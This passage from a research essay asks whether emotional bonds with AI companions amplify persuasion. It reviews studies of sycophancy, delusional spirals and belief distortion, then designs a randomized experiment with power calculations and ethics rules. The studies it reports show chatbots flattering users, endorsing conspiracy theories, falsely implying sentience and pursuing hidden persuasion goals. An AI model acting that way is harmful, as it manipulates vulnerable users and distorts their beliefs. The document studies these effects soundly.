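Users' reactions to updates are better evidence of a bond with a particular persona. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor. Boles reports that De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts about the two products from the 30 days before and after these updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also rose, and users described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else".

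If users valued only the service, a change in the chatbot's manner shouldn't feel like losing someone. But some of the anger was presumably about the service, since Replika's subscribers lost a feature they may have been paying for. People who post on Reddit are also likely to be heavier users than average, and contented users have little reason to post about an update.

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that users can carry much of their attitude over to a new chatbot, though the grief suggests that some of it is lost. If relational trust is tied to a particular persona, an update could suddenly reduce a companion's influence even if its arguments were just as good. The Reddit study did not test whether updates have this effect.

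### What interviews can reveal

Interviews can show what a bond means to the person who has it. Fabes and colleagues summarise several studies of Replika users. Some users described a friendship in which trust and self-disclosure grew over time, while others treated the relationship as a game or a way to reflect on themselves. A survey that counted all of them as "companion users" would average over people with very different reasons to listen to the companion.

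They also point out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the chatbot at interaction 500 differs from the one at interaction 10. If the chatbot has become more convincing, an interview can't separate the effect of the user's growing trust from the effect of the chatbot's better-chosen words.

People also can't report influence they didn't notice. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) partly got around this by building a companion called Day with hidden goals for each conversation. After a month, they interviewed the 22 participants and revealed those goals. Some participants felt empowered by knowing, while others became disenchanted and felt manipulated. The Persuasion Knowledge Model predicts the second reaction. But these participants had joined a study rather than chosen a companion, and 22 interviews can't show how common either reaction would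 be.

### Attachment and distorted beliefs in conversation logs

Conversation logs don't depend on what users remember or admit. The largest analysis of them, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

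Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, users seemed to regret their actions or recognise them as not their own. Many of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, which is closer to reliance than to persuasion, and one pattern of regret was "it wasn't me".

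Sharma and colleagues also rated each user's attachment, from none to a sense of identity bound up with the AI. Conversations in which users were more attached generally had more disempowerment potential. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when users were more attached. Of the four risk factors they studied, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with actual harm.

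This is the most direct evidence from everyday use that attachment and distorted beliefs occur together, but the pattern could have several causes other than amplification. The topic of conversation could affect both. Potential for disempowerment was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development, and people probably express more attachment when discussing relationships than when discussing code. An AI model also rated both attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so a remark such as "you understand me better than anyone" could raise both ratings.

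The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether attachment came before the belief or what users thought a month later. They would also have had trouble distinguishing a user who quit after one bad answer from one who returned every night.

In a slightly different pattern, users deferred to the chatbot on moral judgements, asking whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and usually accepted its verdict. Sharma and colleagues found no signs that these verdicts had led users to judge against their own values, but they could have detected this only if users said so in the same conversation.

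User ratings don't help identify the problem, because people tend to be pleased when their suspicions are confirmed. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs were rated more favorably than average.

### Delusions in very long conversations

Some studies start with people who have already come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people, an average of about 20,600 each, who had reported psychological harm or whose families had. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel.

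All 19 users expressed romantic or platonic affection for the chatbot, and all treated it as sentient. The chatbot flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of its messages. In all but one log, it claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient.

The study can't establish that the bond made these people believe what the chatbot told them. The researchers selected people because they had been harmed, and had no comparison group of equally heavy users who were fine. Perhaps nearly everyone who exchanges 20,000 messages with a chatbot expresses affection for it. All 19 users had formed a bond, but we would also need to know how many people who form one come to harm.

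Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced such spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviors associated with these spirals.

Case reports cover more people in less detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the user. It identified delusions in 102 accounts, and the most common theme was that AI is conscious, which appeared in 47 of them. A relative may have noticed the chatbot use only after the person became ill, so these accounts are weak evidence about whether the chatbot use or the illness came first.

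*Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists published cases and what had made each person vulnerable. One case was a 41-year-old man who had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. Before his delusions appeared, he had been using AI heavily at work, taking hormone supplements and barely sleeping. A case report can't show which of these factors mattered. Case reports also leave out people who dismiss a chatbot's first strange claim and close the app.

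### Reinforcing a belief or creating one

A companion can reinforce something a user already suspects or convert them to a view they didn't hold. Most of the persuasion experiments tested something closer to conversion, because their chatbots argued against what participants thought. The logs mostly show reinforcement. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user said, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it.

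Reinforcement can still greatly change what someone believes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a chatbot biased towards agreement can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her. She assumes that the chatbot is honest, and so twice as likely to agree with her if the plot is real. After five agreeing replies, the odds are 32 to 1 and she should be 97% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the plot was real, its replies are not evidence and she should still be at 50%.

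A user can give a chatbot's agreement too much weight without having a bond with it. A bond could make this mistake worse through relational trust, if she thinks that a companion who cares about her would tell her when she was wrong.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influenced each other. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which influence came mainly from the user. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a longer-lasting influence on them. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that users often introduce the sudden jumps in a delusion and the chatbot keeps it going. However, the estimates are based on the order of messages, so they can't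 account for events outside the chat, such as a sleepless night or a quarrel.

The most plausible cases of conversion involve beliefs about the chatbot itself. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, people who talked to the warmer model also ended up more inclined to think AI is conscious. But Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults already believed that some AI systems were sentient, so to identify a conversion, researchers would need to know what the user thought before the chatbot first raised the subject.

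### More persuasive messages or simply more of them

Moore and colleagues' logs also hint at how a bond might contribute. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but romantic roleplay may simply take a long time.

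When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to return it and to imply sentience within the next three messages. The users were less likely than usual to say something delusional in those messages. One might expect the opposite if affection immediately made people more credulous, although three messages is a short time to look for a change of belief.

Exposure could explain the pattern at least as well as amplification, since someone who uses a companion for twice as long hears roughly twice as many of its claims.

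## Test designs that separate the bond from the argument

None of the chatbot experiments described so far combined a randomised bond, an identical argument across groups and a control group that heard no argument. An experiment with all three could directly measure how much the bond amplifies the argument's effect, and would take about two months. The hard parts are keeping the message identical, recruiting enough people, and treating participants decently while trying to win their affection and then change their minds.

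### A two-month experiment

For the first four weeks, participants chat every weekday with one of two randomly assigned versions of the same assistant. The relationship-seeking version talks about itself, shows emotion and takes a personal interest in the user. The neutral version is polite and useful but impersonal. Both have the same name, memory and underlying model, and they discuss the same everyday subjects, none of them related to the later message. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for this phase. It used steering vectors so that participants couldn't prompt the assistant to change its manner. Moderate warmth would be best, since it produced the most attachment in that trial.

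Researchers should pilot each friendly behaviour separately, because some can lower people's trust in a chatbot. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of humanlike behaviour in chatbots, women in a US sample found companion-like chatbots slightly less likeable than others, and had less affective and cognitive trust in them. Men and younger participants showed no significant effects. Claims to have a relationship with the user consistently lowered both kinds of trust, so researchers might leave out lines like "I'm so glad we're friends".

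The manipulation check comes at the end of the fourth week. On a page outside the chat, participants answer questions about closeness, separation distress and perceived goodwill, and separate questions about competence. If attachment doesn't differ between the two groups, the rest of the experiment can only test the effect of how the chatbot talks. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they need, for example 0.3 standard deviations. Participants also give their opinions on a dozen policies, including the target policy.

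A few days later, the computer randomises participants again. They receive either a persuasive message about the target policy or a control message of the same length on a topic such as the history of lighthouses. The message comes from either the assistant they know or a new one, which has a different name and introduces itself in one sentence. Participants give their opinions immediately afterwards, again outside the chat, and once more four weeks later.

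This makes eight groups. The table shows invented results on a 100-point scale. Each effect is the difference in scores between people who got the persuasive message and people who got the control message under the same conditions.

| Version used for four weeks | Who delivers the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | Familiar assistant | 6.0 points |
| Relationship-seeking | Stranger | 4.5 |
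| Neutral | Familiar assistant | 4.5 |
| Neutral | Stranger | 4.0 |

Different comparisons answer different questions:

- Does a month of warmth make the assistant more persuasive? The familiar assistant moves people by 6.0 points if it was warm and 4.5 if it was neutral, so warmth adds 1.5 points.
- Does a month of warmth make people easier for any AI to persuade? The stranger moves people by 4.5 points if their own assistant was warm and 4.0 if it was neutral, so 0.5 of the 1.5 points may have nothing to do with the particular persona.
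- Does familiarity help without warmth? Among users of the neutral version, the familiar assistant beats the stranger by 0.5 points, perhaps because it has a good track record.
- Does a warm relationship with this persona add anything beyond general openness and familiarity? The familiar assistant's lead over the stranger is 1.5 points for users of the warm version and 0.5 for users of the neutral one. The difference of 1.0 point is the best estimate of what the relationship itself contributes.

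The survey four weeks later shows whether the extra persuasion lasts. If the message still has an effect but the warm persona's advantage is gone, the bond probably worked as a simple cue rather than by making people think harder about the argument.

### Keeping the words the same

In this design, the researchers use a yoked persuasive message, which they write or record once and deliver unchanged in every condition. If the warm assistant wrote its own message, that message might mention the user's commute or use a gentler argument, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bond or the message had caused any difference in persuasion.

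The text has to sound plausible from both versions of the chatbot. "I've been worrying about you in all that traffic" would be bizarre from the neutral one, and a list of statistics might sound cold from the warm one. Researchers could ask people who have used one version in a pilot study to rate how natural each draft sounds. A mismatch would bias the result. For example, if a normally chatty companion suddenly writes formally, its users may become suspicious, and the experiment would understate amplification.

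A fixed message also can't answer questions. The assistant could say it will discuss the subject another day, or users could choose from a few prepared replies, as in Schulman and Bickmore's experiment. Either would feel less natural than an ordinary chat. The yoked design measures what the bond adds to a given argument, and leaves out any persuasive advantage a companion could gain by tailoring its words.

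### Alternative designs

The quickest alternative to a month of conversation is to change only how the source is described. Researchers give all participants the same text, but tell some that it comes from "an AI companion" and others that it comes from "an AI system". They could run this in an afternoon with thousands of people. But describing a relationship doesn't make anyone feel attached, and the label may change other beliefs about the source.

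Replaying transcripts keeps the natural back-and-forth of conversation. Researchers save transcripts of live conversations in which warm and neutral versions of the assistant argue for a policy, then show each transcript to new participants, some of whom have a bond with the assistant. If attached and unattached participants read the same transcript, its wording can't explain a difference in how far it moves them. The weakness is that participants are reading someone else's conversation, so they can't object, and the assistant's requests aren't directed at them. Attached participants might also dislike seeing their companion be affectionate with another person.

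Blocking a companion's memory tests whether tailoring explains its influence. If the companion is just as persuasive when it can't use what the user has told it, tailoring is not the reason. But users readily notice the difference. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose AI had memory gave it 84 out of 100 and the others gave it 33. A companion that forgets a user's bereavement may also lose the user's affection. It would be better to keep memory on during the relationship and block it only while the companion is writing the persuasive message.

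Existing users have stronger bonds with their companions than a four-week study can produce. Researchers could randomly assign them to hear an argument from their own companion or from a new bot, with a control message in each case. Random assignment makes this a fair test of whether the familiar companion is more persuasive for these users. The design can't show how much of the advantage comes from attachment, because users have also had a year to learn how useful their companion is. Hwang and colleagues also found that people who have used companions before seem to transfer some of their bond to a new one, so these users would probably have some bond with the new bot too.

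Existing users are also hard to test in practice because the company controls what the companion writes. A participant could paste in the researchers' text and ask the companion to repeat it, but would then know that it came from the researchers. The company could insert the message itself, but it would then be running a persuasion experiment on its own customers.

Researchers could randomly end access to the persona for half of each group right after the first set of answers, before the follow-up. This helps separate lasting persuasion from the effects of repeated exposure and of loyalty to an assistant that people still use. If the extra persuasion survives only among users who still have the assistant, it depends on the continuing relationship. Losing a companion may upset attached users, which makes this the design most likely to harm participants. Their grief or anger could also change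 their answers, whether or not they still believe the argument.

All of these designs should compare different people rather than the same people before and after they become attached, because the attached condition would otherwise always come second. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Sensed but Not Told*, an experiment with 24 people and a chatbot that could secretly read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants couldn't forget about the sensing once they knew, so the conversations after disclosure always came last. They rated the chatbot less persuasive in those conversations, but it's impossible to tell whether they minded the sensing or were tired of being argued with.

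### Why warmth changes what a model says

Live conversations are more realistic than yoked messages, but making a model warmer also changes its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. They rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

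The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it didn't change significantly when the user expressed closeness to the AI. Models trained on cold versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a researcher who used only those tests could miss the problem.

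Instructing a model to be warm has a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), these instructions raised error rates by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another when users stated false beliefs. Kirk and colleagues found that steered models scored within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model on most of the 12 standard tests at the doses they used, but agreement with users still rose with warmth.

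These changes could bias a test of amplification in either direction. A model that readily agrees will argue less firmly against a user's opinion, which would make the warm persona look less persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and in other experiments chatbots that supplied less information persuaded less. But a warm model that gets facts wrong may make claims more striking than the truth, which could make it look more persuasive.

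One remedy is to have both versions argue using opinions rather than factual claims, as Yazan and colleagues did, so that neither can be more accurate. Alternatively, one model can write the content of each reply without any information about which persona will deliver it, and a second model can put it into the persona's voice. The researchers can then check that the rewriting kept every claim.

### Coding live conversations

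Researchers who allow live conversation should measure how much the content differed between personas. A model can extract each factual claim from the transcripts and restate it as a plain sentence, without greetings or endearments. Raters who don't know which persona made the claim then judge whether it is true, whether it is relevant and how strongly it supports the argument. They should see only the restated claims, because the original transcripts would quickly reveal the warm persona and raters might judge its arguments more kindly. Researchers can then compare the personas on the number of claims per conversation, their accuracy and their average strength.

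Persuasion techniques need a separate set of codes. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used a list of 40 techniques, such as logical appeals, encouragement and alliance building. Two people coded 53 AI replies independently and then discussed their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more than by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.85 across all decisions pooled together but 0.60 when every technique had equal weight, which suggests the coders agreed less about rare techniques. The researchers then tested three models against the human codes and used the best one to code the rest.

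Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, mostly from models that nobody had told to persuade, so it isn't enough to record whether a conversation contains persuasion. The techniques also varied with the subject, with encouragement appearing in 53% of replies about mental health and 20% overall. A control conversation about someone's low mood would therefore contain plenty of persuasion, so a dull subject is a safer choice for the control.

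Coders should also record how often the chatbot asks questions and how long each conversation lasts. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had their body signals. But with those signals, the chatbot also asked questions in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without them, and the conversations were shorter. It may have been more persuasive because it asked fewer questions and made more statements, not because it had detected participants' feelings.

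If the warm persona made fewer claims, adjusting for the number of claims may not isolate the effect of the bond, because that number depends partly on how the user responds. An attached user may raise fewer objections and so hear fewer rebuttals. The adjustment would then compare users who differ in other ways, such as how argumentative they are. It's safer to report the difference in content and use the yoked message to estimate amplification.

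### Why "trust predicts persuasion" doesn't mean that trust causes it

Many studies report that people who trusted a chatbot more were also more persuaded by it, and conclude that trust was the mechanism. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn that such analyses are likely to be biased unless an experiment has varied the mediator, in this case trust, and that even experiments don't remove every source of bias.

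The bias is easy to see in the two equations that a simple mediation analysis uses:

trust = a × warmth + u

persuasion = b × trust + c × warmth + v

Here *a* is the effect of warmth on trust, *b* is the effect of trust on persuasion, and *c* is whatever warmth does by other routes. The terms *u* and *v* cover everything else that affects trust and persuasion. The analysis multiplies *a* by *b* to get the indirect effect through trust. With a large sample, its estimate of *b* is

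b + covariance(u, v) / variance(u)

The second part is zero only if nothing else makes people both more trusting and easier to persuade. Suppose easygoing people trust chatbots more and also change their minds more readily, which gives a covariance of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Even if trust has no effect at all, the estimate of *b* will be 0.3. If warmth raises trust by half a point, the estimated indirect effect will be 0.15, when the true effect is zero. Randomising warmth doesn't fix this, because people's trust still depends on their character.

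Estimates of the indirect effect can also be wrong when people react differently. For example, warmth might raise trust by 2 points in half of the participants, but trust has no effect on persuasion for them. In the other half, warmth might not change trust, but each point of trust adds 2 points of persuasion. Each of the two effects averages 1 across all participants, so multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of 1 point, even though the true indirect effect is zero for every participant.

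An experiment can try to change trust directly, but relational trust is hard to change on its own. A persona that keeps a secret may seem more caring, but also more competent and likeable. An experiment also can't measure the effect of trust on people whose trust it didn't change, such as those who already trusted the persona completely.

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving some participants information about a possible mediator and withholding it from others. In the two-month experiment, researchers could tell a random half of participants that both versions of the assistant had answered 87% of test questions correctly, if that is true. If the warm version's advantage is 1.5 points without this information, a drop to 0.3 with it would mean that beliefs about accuracy explain most of the advantage, while a drop to only 1.4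 would mean they explain little. The researchers would have to check that participants believed the figure, since devoted users may trust their own experience more.

Researchers can also use the random assignment of personas to estimate the effect of attachment. If the warm persona raises attachment by half a standard deviation and persuasion by 0.09, each standard deviation of attachment would appear to add 0.18 to persuasion. This estimate is correct only if the persona affects persuasion through attachment alone. If the persona also makes the assistant seem smarter, part of the 0.18 comes from that impression rather than from attachment.

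### What else the word "friend" tells people

A label can change many beliefs besides the one that interests the researcher. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed this with 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some were told the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The first group also thought it more likely to be rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and an American ally. If they were less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could be the reason. Only 14% of the comparable survey experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

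Calling a chatbot a "friend" probably has the same effect. People may infer that it has known them for a long time, has read their messages, has no commercial motive and isn't an expert on pensions. Similarly, people saw the rational versions of Genç and colleagues' charity chatbot as the least risky when they were optimistic and the most risky when they were pessimistic, so the same style of argument gave different impressions depending on the rest of the chatbot's personality.

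Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which researchers measure beliefs that the treatment should not affect. A researcher comparing a familiar assistant with an unfamiliar one might ask participants how recent they think each one's information is, whether it can search the web, and who paid for the message. If the answers differ between the two assistants, the conditions differ in more than the bond.

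They also compared three remedies. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract did not help. Adding details, such as whether the country was an ally, mostly fixed the beliefs that the details covered and left the others unchanged. In a chatbot study, adding details would mean telling participants that both assistants use the same model and have no sponsor.

The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed a democracy. An assassin shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either survived or died and the army took over. Readers then had less reason to think that the democracy and the dictatorship differed in other ways. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers could truthfully tell participants that a lottery had decided which assistant would deliver the message. Participants would then have no reason to think their companion had been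 chosen because it knew the subject. But they would also realise that the message wasn't the companion's own idea, which might remove some of the influence the experiment is trying to measure. Announcing the lottery to a random half of participants would show how much this matters.

### How many people the experiment needs

The smallest useful version has four groups, one for each combination of a warm or neutral persona with a persuasive or control message. The familiar assistant delivers every message. If each group has *n* people and opinions have a variance of σ², each group's average has a sampling variance of σ²/n. Amplification is a difference between two differences, so it combines four independent averages, whose variances add up to 4σ²/n. Its standard error is the square root of this, or 2σ/√n.

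Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires the true amplification, Δ, to be about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true value must be another 0.84 above that for 80% of repeated experiments to reach it. So

Δ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n

n = 4 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 31.4 × σ²/Δ²

If researchers also measure opinions beforehand, and the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, they need only 36% of this sample size (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The effect of a persuasive conversation used in the table, 0.36 standard deviations, comes from the experiment on basic income.

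| What the bond does | Amplification (standard deviations) | People per group | People per group with an earlier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 25% to an effect of 0.36 | 0.09 | about 3,870 | about 1,390 |
| Adds 50% | 0.18 | about 970 | about 350 |
| Doubles the effect | 0.36 | about 240 | about 90 |
| Adds 25% to an effect of 0.24 | 0.06 | about 8,720 | about 3,140 |

Detecting a 25% amplification therefore takes about 5,600 people, even with a good earlier measure. Paying each of them for three hours at £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, would cost about £200,000 in wages alone. With the 1,820 people who finished Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the same four-group design could detect an amplification of about 0.16, or 44% of the original effect.

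A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the standard error of the 0.36 estimate was 0.027 with 1,406 people. It would have been at least 0.053 without any earlier measures, so including them reduced the error about as much as a single earlier measure that had a correlation of 0.86 with the outcome. However, participants had answered the same questions just before the conversation, and the correlation would be lower if a few days had passed.

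A yoked message requires a larger sample, as the last row of the table shows. In the large *Science* study, conversations were roughly one and a half times as persuasive as a fixed 200-word text. A fixed message might therefore have an effect of 0.24 instead of 0.36, and the experiment would need more than twice as many people to detect the same percentage of amplification. Follow-up surveys also need larger samples. If every effect shrinks by 40% within a month, detecting the remaining amplification takes 2.8 times as many people.

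Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by randomly assigning people to a message for the policy or a message against it, instead of comparing one message with a control. If the messages move people by 0.36 in opposite directions, the gap between them is 0.72, and a 25% amplification would add 0.18. With attitudes also measured beforehand, the experiment would need only about 350 people per group. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because some people would hear an argument they already agree with and have little room to move. This design also can't show how far either message moved people compared with no message.

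Testing several topics per participant also reduces the number of people needed. If each participant gives opinions on six policies and hears arguments about a random three of them, about 930 people could provide the 5,600 measurements. In practice the study would need more, because some people are easier to persuade on every topic, and participants may get suspicious when their assistant argues about politics for the third time in a week.

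The full experiment with eight groups needs four times as many people as the four-group comparison. To isolate the relationship with a particular persona, it combines eight averages instead of four, so each group must be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups. Detecting an amplification of 0.09 would take about 22,000 people, even with the earlier measure. A sensible plan would be to make the four-group comparison the main test and add smaller groups with a stranger, which could still detect a large difference.

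All these figures refer to the difference between the two persona groups, which will be small if the warm persona barely increases attachment. Strengthening the manipulation therefore helps more than adding a few hundred participants.

### When people drop out

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if more people quit with one persona than with the other. Suppose 70% of participants are receptive to chatbots and a message moves them by 6 points, while the other 30% are resistant and move by 1 point. The average effect is 4.5 points with either persona. If half of the resistant people assigned to the neutral assistant get bored and quit, the average effect among those who remain in that group rises to 5.1 points. If nobody quits the warm persona, its average stays at 4.5, so it appears 0.6 points less persuasive even though the bond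 had no effect.

The bias could also go the other way, for example if resistant people find the warm persona creepy. Since the computer randomises the message after the four weeks, earlier dropout can't bias the estimated effect of the message on those who remain, but it can still leave different kinds of people in the two persona groups.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, 91% of participants who had at least one conversation finished the month, and dropout did not differ between conditions. The results also held when they reweighted the participants to account for those who were missing. At that completion rate, an experiment that needs 5,600 people at the end would need to recruit about 6,200.

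The best protection against uneven dropout is to keep surveying people who stop chatting. Researchers can pay them separately for the opinion surveys, send them the message anyway, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to. They should also avoid using the assistant to keep people in the study. In one weekly task in Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants discussed with the AI whether they were willing to continue. If a warm persona is better at persuading people to stay, it could itself cause dropout to differ between groups.

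### The ethics of creating a bond in order to use it

Researchers running this experiment make participants fond of a persona and then use that fondness to try to influence them. They would criticise a company for doing the same. However, companies may already be doing this without measuring the effect, and a small controlled study could show whether the public needs protection. These reasons justify the experiment only if the risk to each participant is low.

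The bond can do harm even if nobody is persuaded. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm model rather than a cold one, one more showed a pattern they associate with dependency, in which separation distress rises while enjoyment falls. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters, the figure was one in 11. If 2,800 people used the warm persona in an experiment like this one, about 120 more would show the pattern, or about 250 if their conversations were emotional. Most would probably recover quickly after the study, but researchers should not assume so. Everyday subjects such as cooking and travel would be safer, though they may also produce a weaker bond.

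The chatbot should argue about a topic on which participants lose nothing by changing their minds, such as whether a city should replace its buses with trams. Health, money, relationships and imminent elections are unsuitable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that even a short conversation can have lasting effects. In that study, a chatbot presented as a neutral ethics coach followed instructions to push people's moral ratings in a chosen direction. A harmless topic is especially important in the two-month experiment because participants won't learn the full purpose until after the last survey. However, results about trams may not apply to decisions people care about.

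Participants can't give fully informed consent without learning what the experiment is testing, which could change how they respond. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the assistant's personality varies, that the assistant may try to change some of their opinions, and that the researchers will explain the details at the end. They can then consent knowing that some details are being withheld. The assistant should never claim to be human or promise to stay. Wei and colleagues also limited their deception. They kept the sensing secret for only two conversations about everyday opinions and let participants stop at any time.

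Debriefing should address both the participant's opinion and their relationship with the persona. Researchers should give participants the best arguments on the other side, explain that an instruction or a steering vector produced the persona's affection, and let them withdraw their data. Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefs and ended with a long session that included advice about relationships with AI. A participant who is upset about losing the persona may need shorter and less frequent conversations over a week or two, instead of a notice that the server has closed.

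Researchers should write down stopping rules before they start. A participant might be withdrawn after any sign of suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs, two consecutive weeks of very high separation distress, or a sharp increase in time spent with the assistant at night. An independent committee could also compare the groups' emotional health every week and end the warm condition if that group falls behind by more than an agreed amount, such as 0.2 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and participants used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring, but someone else still has to watch for signs of harm because users who are becoming too attached may be especially unlikely to press the button.
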